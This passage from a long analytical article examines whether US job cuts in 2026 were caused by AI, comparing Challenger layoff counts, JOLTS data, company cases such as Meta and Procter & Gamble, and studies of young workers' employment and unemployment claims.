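Two surveys from the spring suggest that such changes had not yet spread far. Docebo, which sells AI training software, found that 91% of organizations had not used AI to fundamentally change their workforce, according to IT Brew. In a March survey by ResumeBuilder.com, 26% of companies expected to have laid off workers by the end of the year to fund AI. Together, the results suggest that companies were cutting jobs more to free up money for AI than to replace workers with it. However, the surveys used different samples, and both companies sell services that benefit from worry about jobs and skills.

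Walsh's doubts about productivity-driven layoffs also date from April, and AI tools have improved since. But Magrini still saw no mass replacement in labor data in October.

### Whether the savings last

Earlier cost-cutting gives reason to doubt that work disappears when companies cut jobs. Gartner reported in October 2025 that 65% of organizations had gone through several rounds of cost-cutting in recent years, but only 11% had sustained the reductions into a third year. Large companies usually lost the savings within a few years as they rehired or retrained staff, who then asked for higher pay. Walsh also saw dismissed employees return as contractors.

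The finding would lower the estimate of Meta's savings. If they lasted two years instead of five, they would total $4.8 billion before severance, or about 4% of the $125 billion.

However, Gartner's figures cover cost-cutting in general. A company whose AI tools do the work should be able to keep its savings longer than one that left the work undone. For employers that cut jobs in early 2026, the third year starts in 2028, so it is too early to judge them by whether their savings last.

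*US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (James, 2026) reports that technology led all industries in both layoffs and hiring in Challenger's data published in June. Through April, though, the industry had announced plans to hire only 2,230 people, compared with 85,411 job cuts. These figures do not show whether the new employees do the same work as those who left.

Sara Eide of Robert Half told Halverson that 60% of employers planned to add permanent staff in 2026 but had become more selective. They still needed machine-learning engineers, data analysts and data scientists, among others. If a company dismisses a recruiter and hires a machine-learning engineer, its headcount stays the same, but the recruiter's job is still gone.

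### AI as a reason outside technology

AI costs explain layoffs less well at companies that do not build large data centers. Chemical makers announced 4,975 job cuts from January to April 2026, nearly all of them in January, and the total was up 167% from a year earlier. Andy Challenger said the companies mainly cited AI, but that foreign competition was also causing them to cut workers.

A chemical company may move some money from salaries to AI software, but the amounts are likely to be much smaller than at Meta or Amazon. The remaining explanations are replacement of workers by AI, whether actual or only planned, and AI washing. Foreign competition alone would be enough to explain some of the cuts, which is a reason to question the industry's explanation. To support a claim of replacement, a manufacturer would need to show which laboratory, office or plant tasks it had automated.

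By November, most job cuts attributed to AI came from outside technology. Employers in all industries cited AI for 20,992 cuts that month, while technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for any reason, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). At least 14,043 of the AI cuts, or two-thirds, must therefore have come from other industries.

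Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, wants 20% to 30% fewer employees in product supply by 2030, partly because of AI, according to Human Resources Director. The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Andy Challenger said such companies were tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how the work gets done. These plans are closer to replacing workers than to shifting budgets, but meeting a 2030 target depends on what AI and other automation can do by then.

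## Job cuts from April to November 2026

Technology companies announced 87,106 job cuts in the second quarter of 2026, 67% more than the 52,050 in the first quarter. From July to October they announced 32,345, fewer than in May alone. Cuts for which employers cited AI rose and fell similarly until November, when they jumped while technology cuts stayed low.

| Month in 2026 | All industries | Technology | Citing AI | AI's share of all cuts |
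|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April | 83,387 | 33,361 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,242 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 15,503 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 9,867 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 6,103 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 10,799 | about 3,900 | about 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 5,576 | under 1,312 | under 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 6,949 | 20,992 | 28% |

Blumenfeld gives a total of 178,450 technology cuts through November, and subtracting the other months leaves 5,576 for October. The Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports 142,393 AI-related cuts through November, with more than 16 times as many in November as in October. Subtracting the other months leaves 5,226 for September and October together, of which October had fewer than 1,312.

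### The spring peak

Technology job cuts in May were the highest in two years, James reported. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts, compared with 31,039 in October 2025. AI was the leading reason for the third month in a row, according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*.

Industries outside technology together announced 139,136 cuts in the second quarter, down from 165,312 in the first, although cuts also rose in some of them, such as government and services. The overall total therefore grew by only 4%. Technology cuts in the second quarter were more than double the 39,117 announced in the same quarter of 2025.

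Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May, roughly 10% of its workforce and half the number Reuters had reported in March as possible. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that publicly tied layoffs to AI. The remarks Meta's finance chief made to investors on April 29 fit a budget shift better than the replacement of workers by AI. Because of the date of those remarks, Challenger may have counted the cuts in April. Whether counted in April or May, they make up about 9% of the technology total for the second quarter.

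Microsoft's retirement offer would add about 8,750 job cuts in April if Challenger counted everyone eligible, a quarter of the technology sector's total that month. Snap also cut its workforce by 16% in April. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, and Cisco, which makes network equipment, cut jobs that spring.

Technology cuts in the second quarter were probably spread across more companies than those in the first. In the first quarter, Amazon, Dell and Block accounted for 60% of the cuts, and all other companies for about 21,050. In the second quarter, companies other than Meta and Microsoft accounted for about 70,000, though some of these may come from other very large layoffs that Challenger did not name.

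Oracle could be one of them. Its annual report in June showed 21,000 fewer employees than a year earlier. Challenger had counted Dell's yearly decline in March, but technology's total for June was 15,503, so it did not count Oracle's the same way that month. Challenger may have counted an estimate of Oracle's layoffs earlier. Texas had about 24,700 cuts in January, April, May and June combined, enough to include an Oracle entry of 10,000 or more.

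Most of the 74,098 job cuts attributed to AI in the second quarter were probably in technology. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), Andy Challenger said that AI-related cuts had been limited outside the industry. The firm had found only one case in health care, in which a California telehealth provider cut 39 jobs in October 2025. If nearly all the second-quarter AI cuts were at technology companies, AI was the cited reason for up to 85% of technology's cuts, compared with at most 53% in the first quarter. At least 337 of the AI cuts were in other industries, because AI cuts exceeded technology cuts by that number in May.

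In May and June, technology companies also announced plans to hire about 12,500 people, compared with 2,230 in the first four months of the year. This was a little under one planned hire for every four job cuts over the same two months.

### The quiet months

Technology cuts fell by 59% in June. The season explains little of the slowdown, although Blumenfeld reports that Andy Challenger called it typical for summer. From 1989 to 2025, employers announced on average only 3% fewer cuts in the third quarter than in the second. In 2026 they announced 43% fewer, and technology companies announced 69% fewer. Employers also announced the fewest October cuts since 2023, according to Bramwell's *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (2026).

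By early October Andy Challenger had a different explanation. He said companies were waiting because of high energy costs, an uncertain outlook for the war in Iran, rising interest rates and a possible surge in health care costs. *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026) quotes him and adds that the Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates for the first time in three years. Employers announced plans to hire 90,787 people in September, the fewest for any September since 2011.

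Employers' waiting explains the weak hiring better than it explains the low number of layoffs. Higher costs and interest rates normally push employers to cut jobs, and Andy Challenger had blamed rising rates for the layoffs of early 2023. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, thought lasting high energy and material costs would eventually force companies to dismiss marginal workers to protect their profits, but he saw no sign of it yet. Stephen Stanley, an economist at Santander, pointed to the opposite risk, that layoffs might stay so low that the labor market overheats, though he considered that outcome still distant.

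Part of the decline was a return to normal. August had the fewest cuts for that month since 2022, but Andy Challenger said the total was about average since the mid-2010s. In technology, many of the companies that wanted to reorganize around AI may have already done so in the spring.

AI cuts also fell faster than technology cuts. Companies cited AI for at most 57% of technology cuts in August, at most about 37% in September and less than a quarter in October. Technology companies therefore seem to have given other reasons more often. They may have become more careful about their wording. In the report on July's cuts, published in early August, Andy Challenger said that naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors but put off employees and job applicants. He expected new regulation to make companies more guarded.

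The number of job cuts attributed to AI fell by about 97% between May and October, even though AI systems kept improving. The count is therefore unlikely to track what AI can do.

In the quiet months a handful of employers could move the national total. August's cuts were 58% above July's, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) identifies the main sources of the increase:

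- Consumer products companies announced 10,057 cuts, driven by Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder.
- Telecommunications companies announced 4,113, nearly all in one restructuring.
- The meat producer Tyson accounted for nearly a third of the 7,982 cuts in the food industry and blamed a historic shortage of cattle. Challenger's table of reasons has an entry for "Cattle Shortage" with exactly 2,500 cuts, apparently all Tyson's.

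Without these cuts, August's total would have been about 36,200, only 8% more than July's. One company may also have had a large effect on July's figures. Microsoft announced another round of layoffs that month, and Washington state had 5,315 cuts. If most of them were Microsoft's, the company accounted for around half of technology's July total.

### November and the shift to other industries

November's 75,321 cuts were the most for that month since 2022. Employers cited market and economic conditions for a third of them and AI for 28%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Andy Challenger said AI "was back in a big way" as a reason for cuts, now at consumer products makers and insurers as well as technology companies. His examples were Procter & Gamble (P&G) and the insurer Allstate, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie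 job cuts to AI* (2026). P&G plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

Challenger's state and industry totals suggest how large the P&G and Allstate entries were. P&G is based in Ohio, where cuts rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. If other Ohio employers cut about as many jobs as in November 2025, P&G's entry was around 14,400. Allstate is based in Illinois, where cuts rose by about 5,100. Insurers nationwide announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate's entry was probably around 5,000.

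If Challenger attributed all of the two companies' cuts to AI, they would make up, by rough estimate, more than nine-tenths of November's AI cuts. The published totals show that at least 8,332 AI cuts came from industries other than technology and insurance, because that many would remain even if employers had attributed every cut in those two industries to AI. P&G is the obvious candidate for the source.

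*More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements* (Puri, 2026) gives a much lower number for P&G, 7,000 planned cuts. If Challenger had recorded those 7,000 cuts in November, other Ohio employers would have had to announce about 8,800 that month, more than the whole state announced from January to July. The 7,000 would fit better with P&G's announcement in August, when Ohio had 8,743 cuts.

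Challenger also appears to have listed P&G's August cuts under a reason other than AI. If those cuts made up most of Ohio's total that month, Challenger must have listed most of them that way, because employers in all industries cited AI for only 3,462 cuts in August. The stated reason for P&G's cuts would then have changed from restructuring, or something similar, to AI within three months. The two plans may also overlap, in which case Challenger counted some jobs twice.

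Large employers outside technology had cited AI before November. The chemical maker Dow probably supplied much of January's AI total, and Visa's cuts in July were filed under AI, but the November entries were larger. Two big companies show that the explanation has spread beyond technology, but they don't establish a general trend among manufacturers or insurers.

P&G also accounts for the increase over the previous year. Without its 14,400 job cuts, November's total would have been about 60,900, 15% below November 2025 instead of 6% above it. According to 24/7 Wall St., the economist Ben Ayres thought that unemployment claims still pointed to low layoffs and rising job openings.

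### Counting a four-year plan

Spread evenly over the four years to 2030, instead of counted in a single month, P&G's estimated cuts would be much less conspicuous:

14,400 cuts ÷ 48 months = 300 cuts a month

On that basis, November's AI count would fall from 20,992 to about 6,900, and AI's share of all cuts from 28% to 11%. Each of the following 47 months would gain 300 cuts. The count would also have to include the current portions of plans from earlier years. Over a long period, the two methods give the same total if companies carry out their plans, so the problem is mainly with comparing individual months.

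The size of the entry is uncertain too, because P&G announced a range. If the estimated 14,400 is a 30% reduction, a 20% reduction would be 9,600.

A four-year plan may also require few dismissals. If 5% of a workforce retired or resigned each year and the company replaced nobody, the workforce would shrink by nearly 19% in four years. At 7% a year it would shrink by 25%. At these assumed rates, a company could come close to P&G's lower target through attrition alone.

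More than 4,000 workers are due to lose their jobs in December 2026, according to state WARN notices cited in *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026). The ice cream maker Dreyer's accounts for 2,346 of them and the cable company Comcast for 875. WARN notices miss smaller layoffs, so this total is not directly comparable with the 75,321 cuts announced in November, but it does show that most of the people affected by those announcements won't be out of work by the end of the year.

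### The year to November

Technology job cuts were 40% higher in the first quarter than in the same period of 2025. For the year to date, they were 83% higher through June and 16% higher through November. The table shows cumulative technology cuts from January.

| Through | 2026 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March | 52,050 | 37,097 | +40% |
| June | 139,156 | 76,214 | +83% |
| September | 165,925 | 107,878 | +54% |
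| October | 171,501 | 141,159 | +21% |
| November | 178,450 | 153,536 | +16% |

The steepest fall came between September and October, mostly because October 2025 had 33,281 technology cuts, including large layoffs at Amazon, while October 2026 had 5,576. The comparison with 2025 will change little in December, since technology companies announced only 909 cuts in December 2025.

The 178,450 technology cuts through November already exceed the total for any full calendar year in Challenger's records, including 2001, which had 168,395. For now, the record again depends on the 11,000 Dell job cuts that Challenger apparently took from the company's annual filing. Without them, the total would be 167,450, or 945 fewer than in 2001, with December still to be counted.

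Employers in all industries announced 692,510 cuts through November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total for the period since 2023. Much of the decline again came from government, where cuts fell by 92%. Cuts outside government and technology fell by about 30%. As a result, technology's share of all cuts doubled from 13% to 26%.

Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts through November, or 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier. Six in ten of these came from April to July. AI was the leading reason for the year through August, but market and economic conditions may have overtaken it by the end of November. That would have taken only about 12,200 cuts attributed to those conditions in September and October combined, or 14% of all cuts in those two months. Market conditions were the leading reason in September.

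## What other labor data say about AI and layoffs

US employers laid off or discharged about 5.2 million people in the first quarter of 2026, according to the government's JOLTS survey. The 217,362 job cuts Challenger counted equal about 4% of that total, and the 27,645 cuts that employers attributed to AI equal about 0.5%. Even if those employers were all right about the cause, layoffs openly attributed to AI were a very small part of all layoffs.

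AI could still have a larger effect in technology, or on people whom companies never hired. Government data and several studies from 2025 and 2026 provide stronger evidence that AI has affected the hiring of young workers than that it has caused layoffs.

### Other counts of technology layoffs

eWeek's *Tech Sector Cuts 45,800 Jobs in March* (2026) reports that the website Layoffs.fyi counted 92,272 layoffs at 98 companies in the first quarter. That is 77% more than Challenger's 52,050.

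That number probably covers more than the first quarter. eWeek published it on April 29, and NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) gives about the same number of layoffs and companies for the year "so far". If the total includes the 8,000 jobs Meta planned to cut, at most about 84,000 of the layoffs were in the first quarter.

Oracle's layoffs account for most of the remaining gap between the Layoffs.fyi and Challenger counts. eWeek puts them at about 30,000 worldwide, including around 12,000 in India, and Challenger left them out. Replacing the 30,000 with Oracle's net decline of 21,000 jobs over its fiscal year would lower the Layoffs.fyi figure to about 75,000, and adding 21,000 to Challenger's count would raise it to 73,050.

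The two results are close partly by coincidence, because the counts cover different companies. Layoffs.fyi includes employers based abroad, such as the Australian software company Atlassian, which cut 1,600 jobs. Challenger's total includes 11,000 jobs at Dell, most of which were lost in 2025. Quinn (2026), in *Tech Layoffs Jump 40% in Q1'26 as AI Fever Spikes*, mistakenly describes them as cuts Dell made "so far this year", which is easy to infer from the Challenger report.

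Other trackers differ even more:

- Tech Jacks Solutions' *Q1 2026 Tech Layoffs Reach 78,557, Nearly Half Attributed to AI* repeats a count of 78,557 layoffs from January 1 to April 1, but warns that the number depends on the method. The AI share is compatible with Challenger's data, which allow for anything up to 53% of technology cuts.
- TrueUp, a job search platform, had counted over 135,700 people by mid-May, according to CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). It includes people affected by cuts that companies have announced but not yet made.
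- Revelio Labs' estimate of about 6,000 US technology layoffs a month, which Nickelsburg reported, would be 18,000 in a quarter, about a third of Challenger's figure.

Layoffs.fyi and Challenger show opposite trends in technology layoffs. From 2024 to 2025, the Layoffs.fyi count fell 20%, from 152,922 to 122,549, while Challenger's total rose 15%, from 133,988 to 154,445. TrueUp counted about 246,000 in 2025, twice as many as Layoffs.fyi. Any claim that technology layoffs reached a record should therefore specify the tracker. Comparing one tracker's figure for this year with another's for last year doesn't show whether layoffs rose or fell.

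### Announced cuts and actual layoffs

JOLTS estimates how many people lost their jobs, based on a sample of about 21,000 US workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) defines layoffs and discharges as involuntary separations initiated by the employer. The count includes people fired for cause and seasonal workers whose jobs end, but not people who retire. It would exclude employees who accepted Microsoft's retirement offer and anyone Oracle dismissed in India.

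The next table compares these estimates with Challenger's count. The figures from June on come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*. The last column is Challenger's total for all industries divided by the JOLTS total.

| Month in 2026 | JOLTS, all industries | JOLTS, information sector | Challenger, all industries | Challenger, technology | Challenger total as a share of JOLTS |
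|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 1,660,000 | 50,000 | 108,435 | 22,291 | 6.5% |
| February | 1,714,000 | 53,000 | 48,307 | 11,039 | 2.8% |
| March | 1,867,000 | 66,000 | 60,620 | 18,720 | 3.2% |
| June | 1,785,000 | 54,000 | 45,849 | 15,503 | 2.6% |
| July | 1,702,000 | 38,000 | 33,429 | 9,867 | 2.0% |
| August | 1,768,000 | 42,000 | 52,881 | 6,103 | 3.0% |
| September | 1,641,000 | 46,000 | 43,281 | 10,799 | 2.6% |

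In October layoffs fell to 1.567 million, according to Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, and Challenger's total again equaled about 3% of them.

The true share of layoffs that Challenger counted is probably lower, because its count includes jobs abroad, empty positions and voluntary departures. The announcements can still matter even if their share is low, because much of the JOLTS total is ordinary turnover. A quarter of layoffs from January to March were in construction and in leisure and hospitality, where jobs often end with a project or a season.

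The two measures can also move in opposite directions. From March 2025 to March 2026, Challenger's total fell by 78%, while layoffs in JOLTS rose by 272,000, or 17%. The federal cuts of 2025 explain the difference. Challenger counted 216,915 government job cuts in March 2025, nearly all of them federal. In JOLTS, only about 35,000 people left federal jobs that month for any reason, 8,000 of them through layoffs or discharges. Some federal employees left later, and agencies reversed some of the cuts.

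A delay is likely at technology companies too, because JOLTS counts people on paid leave as employed. If Amazon gave employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company, as it did in October 2025, many of January's 16,000 job losses would not appear in JOLTS until the second quarter.

### Layoffs in the information sector

The closest match for technology in JOLTS is the information sector, which had 169,000 layoffs in the first quarter. Challenger's 52,050 technology cuts equal 31% of that number, but they are not a true share of it because the categories differ too much. The information sector includes film, broadcasting and telecommunications, while many technology jobs belong to professional and business services. The two sectors together had 1,535,000 layoffs, and Challenger's technology total equals 3.4% of those.

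Layoffs in the information sector rose to 2.4% of employment in March, from 1.3% a year earlier. That was the largest increase of any sector, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

Part of the March jump could be chance. The rate rose by 0.5 percentage points from February, but a change had to reach 0.7 points to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes*. The increase over the year was 1.1 points, which is less likely to be chance. Layoffs at private workplaces with at least 5,000 employees also rose, from 18,000 in February to 42,000 in March, and the bureau listed that increase among the month's changes.

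By September the information sector's layoff rate had fallen to 1.7%, still above the 1.3% of September 2025. Challenger's count of technology job cuts fell much further, from 38,242 in May to 6,103 in August. Both sources therefore suggest that technology layoffs rose in early 2026 and eased over the summer, but the swings are smaller in the official JOLTS data. JOLTS does not record why employers lay people off, so it can't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

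### Technology employment and the November jobs report

Employment in the information sector was 2.74 million in November 2026, down 109,000, or about 4%, from a year earlier. That is about the level of 2015, according to Wolf Richter's *Where Are the Jobs?* (Wolf Street, 2026). Richter attributes the decline to pandemic overhiring at first and AI later, but payroll data can't separate the two. He also thinks many of these workers now do similar work at locations classified under another industry. Professional and business services, which include many technology jobs, gained 197,000 jobs over the same period.

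The sector's job losses slowed to 7,000 in the three months to November, compared with an average of about 27,000 per three months over the past year. A sector can shrink even while its companies hire almost as many people as they lose. In March, when the sector's layoff rate was at its highest in the table, its companies hired 95,000 people while 101,000 left for all reasons. A gap of 6,000 a month would add up to 72,000 jobs a year.

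The weakness in the November jobs report seems to have little to do with technology. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, but the economy lost 6,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, while the information sector gained 1,000 and professional and business services gained 17,000.

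One bad month is also weak evidence of a downturn. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October and that the government had raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000. Unemployment fell to 4% in November from 4.4% in February. The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households, so it can fall in a month when payrolls shrink.

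Demand for office workers may even have recovered a little. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services, which it calls vulnerable to AI, led an increase in job openings in October. The economy-wide openings rate reached 4.6%, up from 4% in December 2025, while hiring and layoff rates held steady. But openings are volatile and may not lead to hires. In professional and business services, they fell by 318,000 in March alone.

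### Studies that find little effect on employment overall

Researchers have mostly looked for AI's effect on jobs by comparing occupations. They estimate each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or how much people already use AI for them. If AI is eliminating jobs, employment should fall more, or unemployment should rise more, in occupations with higher exposure.

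The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, began with a broader measure, the mix of occupations in the whole labor market. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, a smaller share of people should work in the occupations most at risk. The researchers found no such change in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

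A later Yale analysis, from early 2026, similarly found that the mix of occupations had changed, but not fast enough to suggest a major upheaval, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. The lab's October 14 update again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

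These findings are strong evidence against mass replacement, as Lightcast economist Elena Magrini also concluded in October. They are weaker evidence against a narrower effect, because the national mix of occupations would barely change if companies stopped hiring 23-year-old programmers but kept the older ones.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates, one of the groups people worry about most, with unemployment among older graduates and young workers without a degree. It focuses on June, July and August 2026 because new graduates look for work in summer and because 2026 might be the first year with enough AI use to matter.

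Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to either group. Fairlie and Wu then added people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. This raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They found some sign of a link to jobs that can be done remotely.

Their result covers graduates in general, so a problem confined to computer science graduates might not show up in the average. A graduate who fails to find programming work and takes a job in a shop also counts as employed.

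In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo studied jobs and pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI using Anthropic's data on how people use its AI model, Claude, then compared heavily exposed occupations with the rest before and after AI use spread. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in exposed occupations declined by 6.7% after 2023.

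They conclude that companies benefit from AI by holding down wages rather than by cutting staff. That is doubtful, because the decline was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. If AI were the cause, one would expect a clear effect among well-paid programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to it. Some other change in the market for low-paid work could explain the result at least as well.

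### Studies that find fewer jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of harm, using monthly data on individual employees from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The estimate controls for company-wide shocks, so a firm that shrank because of poor sales would not by itself produce the gap.

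The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026 and finds that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. This does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The paper also reports no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy.

Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. Suppose a company has 100 junior programmers, and each year 20% of them resign or get promoted. If it replaces only half of those who leave, it has 90 juniors after one year and 81 after two. That is 19% fewer than if it had replaced everyone, yet it has laid no one off and announced no job cuts for Challenger to count.

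Several findings in the paper point to AI as a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap remains after leaving out technology companies and computer occupations, so overhiring in technology does not fully explain it. It also remains after controlling for exposure to higher interest rates and for remote work.

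Other findings suggest that AI is not the only cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in ADP's data, which come only from companies that use ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results early indicators rather than causal estimates.

In 2023, AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a widely used coding test. In 2024, they solved 71.7%. They can hardly have replaced many junior programmers before they improved, so any decline in late 2022 and early 2023 must have had other causes. But the gap has kept widening as AI systems improved, and overhiring should matter less each year.

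In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found a similar pattern by following people in and out of unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

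Slower job finding can raise unemployment considerably on its own. If a share *s* of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at:

*s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

With *s* at 1% and *f* at 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. If *f* drops to 20% and *s* stays the same, unemployment rises to 4.8%. These rates are made up, but they show that unemployment among programmers could rise by about a quarter without any increase in layoffs.

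Kaymak's result conflicts with the Yale analysis from early 2026, which found that people from highly exposed jobs were unemployed for about as long as before. Kaymak's study is better evidence on this point because it is more recent and directly measures movements between work and unemployment. But people can also be slow to find work because technology companies hired too many people in 2021, often in the exposed occupations.

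*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also suggests that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. This is the most convincing account of AI's effect on employment on current evidence, but the size of the effect is uncertain and may be small outside a few occupations.

### Evidence of more layoffs in California

Unemployment claims are a more direct measure of job loss, and in California they support part of the case that AI has affected layoffs. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sorted new claims by how exposed the claimant's last occupation was to AI. Through May 2026, they found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations.

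Claims increased among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI after late 2022, while claims from workers with little exposure did not change noticeably. The increase was sharp and lasting in the San Francisco Bay Area, and claims were also high in technology industries.

One would expect AI to affect these people and places first, but the end of the pandemic hiring boom also affected them the most. The increase began just as Meta and other companies were laying off people they had hired too quickly. Claims in many of these groups were still high in 2026, which fits a continuing effect of AI better than a one-time correction. But in the September update, the three-month average of claims from exposed occupations fell by 4% or 9%, depending on how the researchers measured exposure.

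### What employers report on New York's layoff form

New York asks employers about AI when they report mass layoffs. Since March 2025, companies filing a WARN notice there have had to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, according to the National Law Review. If they say it did, the state asks them to name the technology.

In nearly a year, New York State received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. None of the employers gave AI as a reason, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

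Zero is surprisingly low, given that employers cited AI for 4.5% of all the job cuts Challenger counted in 2025. At that rate, about 1,270 of the New York workers would have been in notices that mentioned AI. A company can also tick the box if the technology only contributed to the layoff, so one with several reasons, as Block had in February 2026, could do so without claiming that AI had replaced anybody.

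One explanation is AI washing, in which companies cite AI to investors but leave the claim out of filings to a state agency because it is false. Another is that AI did contribute to the layoffs and employers did not report it. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) pointed out before the rule took effect that employers might be reluctant to admit AI's role. Few companies want unions, lawmakers and job applicants to see them listed as employers that cut jobs because of AI.

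The form can't distinguish between the two. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, as saying that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." The figures also cover roughly the first year, so they miss the spring of 2026, when employers cited AI most often. A better test would compare what a company told investors about a layoff with what it told the state.

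### What workers report

Laid-off workers have less reason than their employers to protect the company's image, but they often know less about the decision. James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that 1% of people who were unemployed because of a layoff gave AI or automation as the main reason in a Gallup survey from the first quarter of 2026. The workers answered in their own words.

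That is far below the 13% of Challenger's first-quarter cuts for which employers cited AI. But it is close to the share of all JOLTS layoffs that those AI-related cuts make up, which is 0.5%. This suggests that Challenger's count exaggerates AI's importance mainly because it covers so few ordinary layoffs.

James and Pendell caution that many workers blamed their layoffs on restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and that AI may have influenced those decisions without the workers knowing. Gallup also found that technology workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more often. Companies may be keeping employees with AI skills or cutting departments where AI is less useful. In either case, AI could affect who loses a job without taking over that person's work.

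In a summer YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% said they had received a promotion or similar advancement related to AI.

The survey's 3% would be about 4.7 million people if applied to the roughly 158 million jobs on US payrolls. In Challenger's count, employers had cited AI for only 184,538 job cuts from 2023 through July 2026. Challenger surely misses many small layoffs, but a 25-fold difference is hard to believe. The 3% amounts to fewer than 40 respondents, and the question mentioned AI and gave an example, so some people may have blamed AI for a layoff they would otherwise have described differently. The survey makes it more plausible that Challenger undercounts AI layoffs, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many are missed.

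### How strong the case for AI washing is

Share prices are only weak evidence of AI washing. Dorsey told shareholders that Block was not cutting jobs "because we're in trouble", eWeek reports, and the company's stock jumped.

That reaction can't show how much investors valued the explanation, because they also learned that Block would employ 40% fewer people. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare how share prices moved at companies that made equally large cuts with and without mentioning AI. Companies can also have reasons to avoid naming AI, as Andy Challenger observed in the summer.

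Employers probably overstate AI's role in some layoffs and hide it in others. Overstatement is easier to show in individual cases, such as when a company began cutting jobs before it mentioned AI, whereas a restructuring that AI made possible can look like an ordinary one from outside. The national data rule out large-scale replacement of workers by AI through 2026, but they would not reveal a few tens of thousands of AI layoffs among more than 1.5 million layoffs a month.

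Layoff counts such as WARN notices, Layoffs.fyi and JOLTS don't include jobs that companies never fill. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that reduced hiring causes most of the gap among young workers, AI can reduce employment even if every layoff attributed to AI in the Challenger report had another cause. Evidence of AI washing therefore can't show that AI has no effect on jobs.

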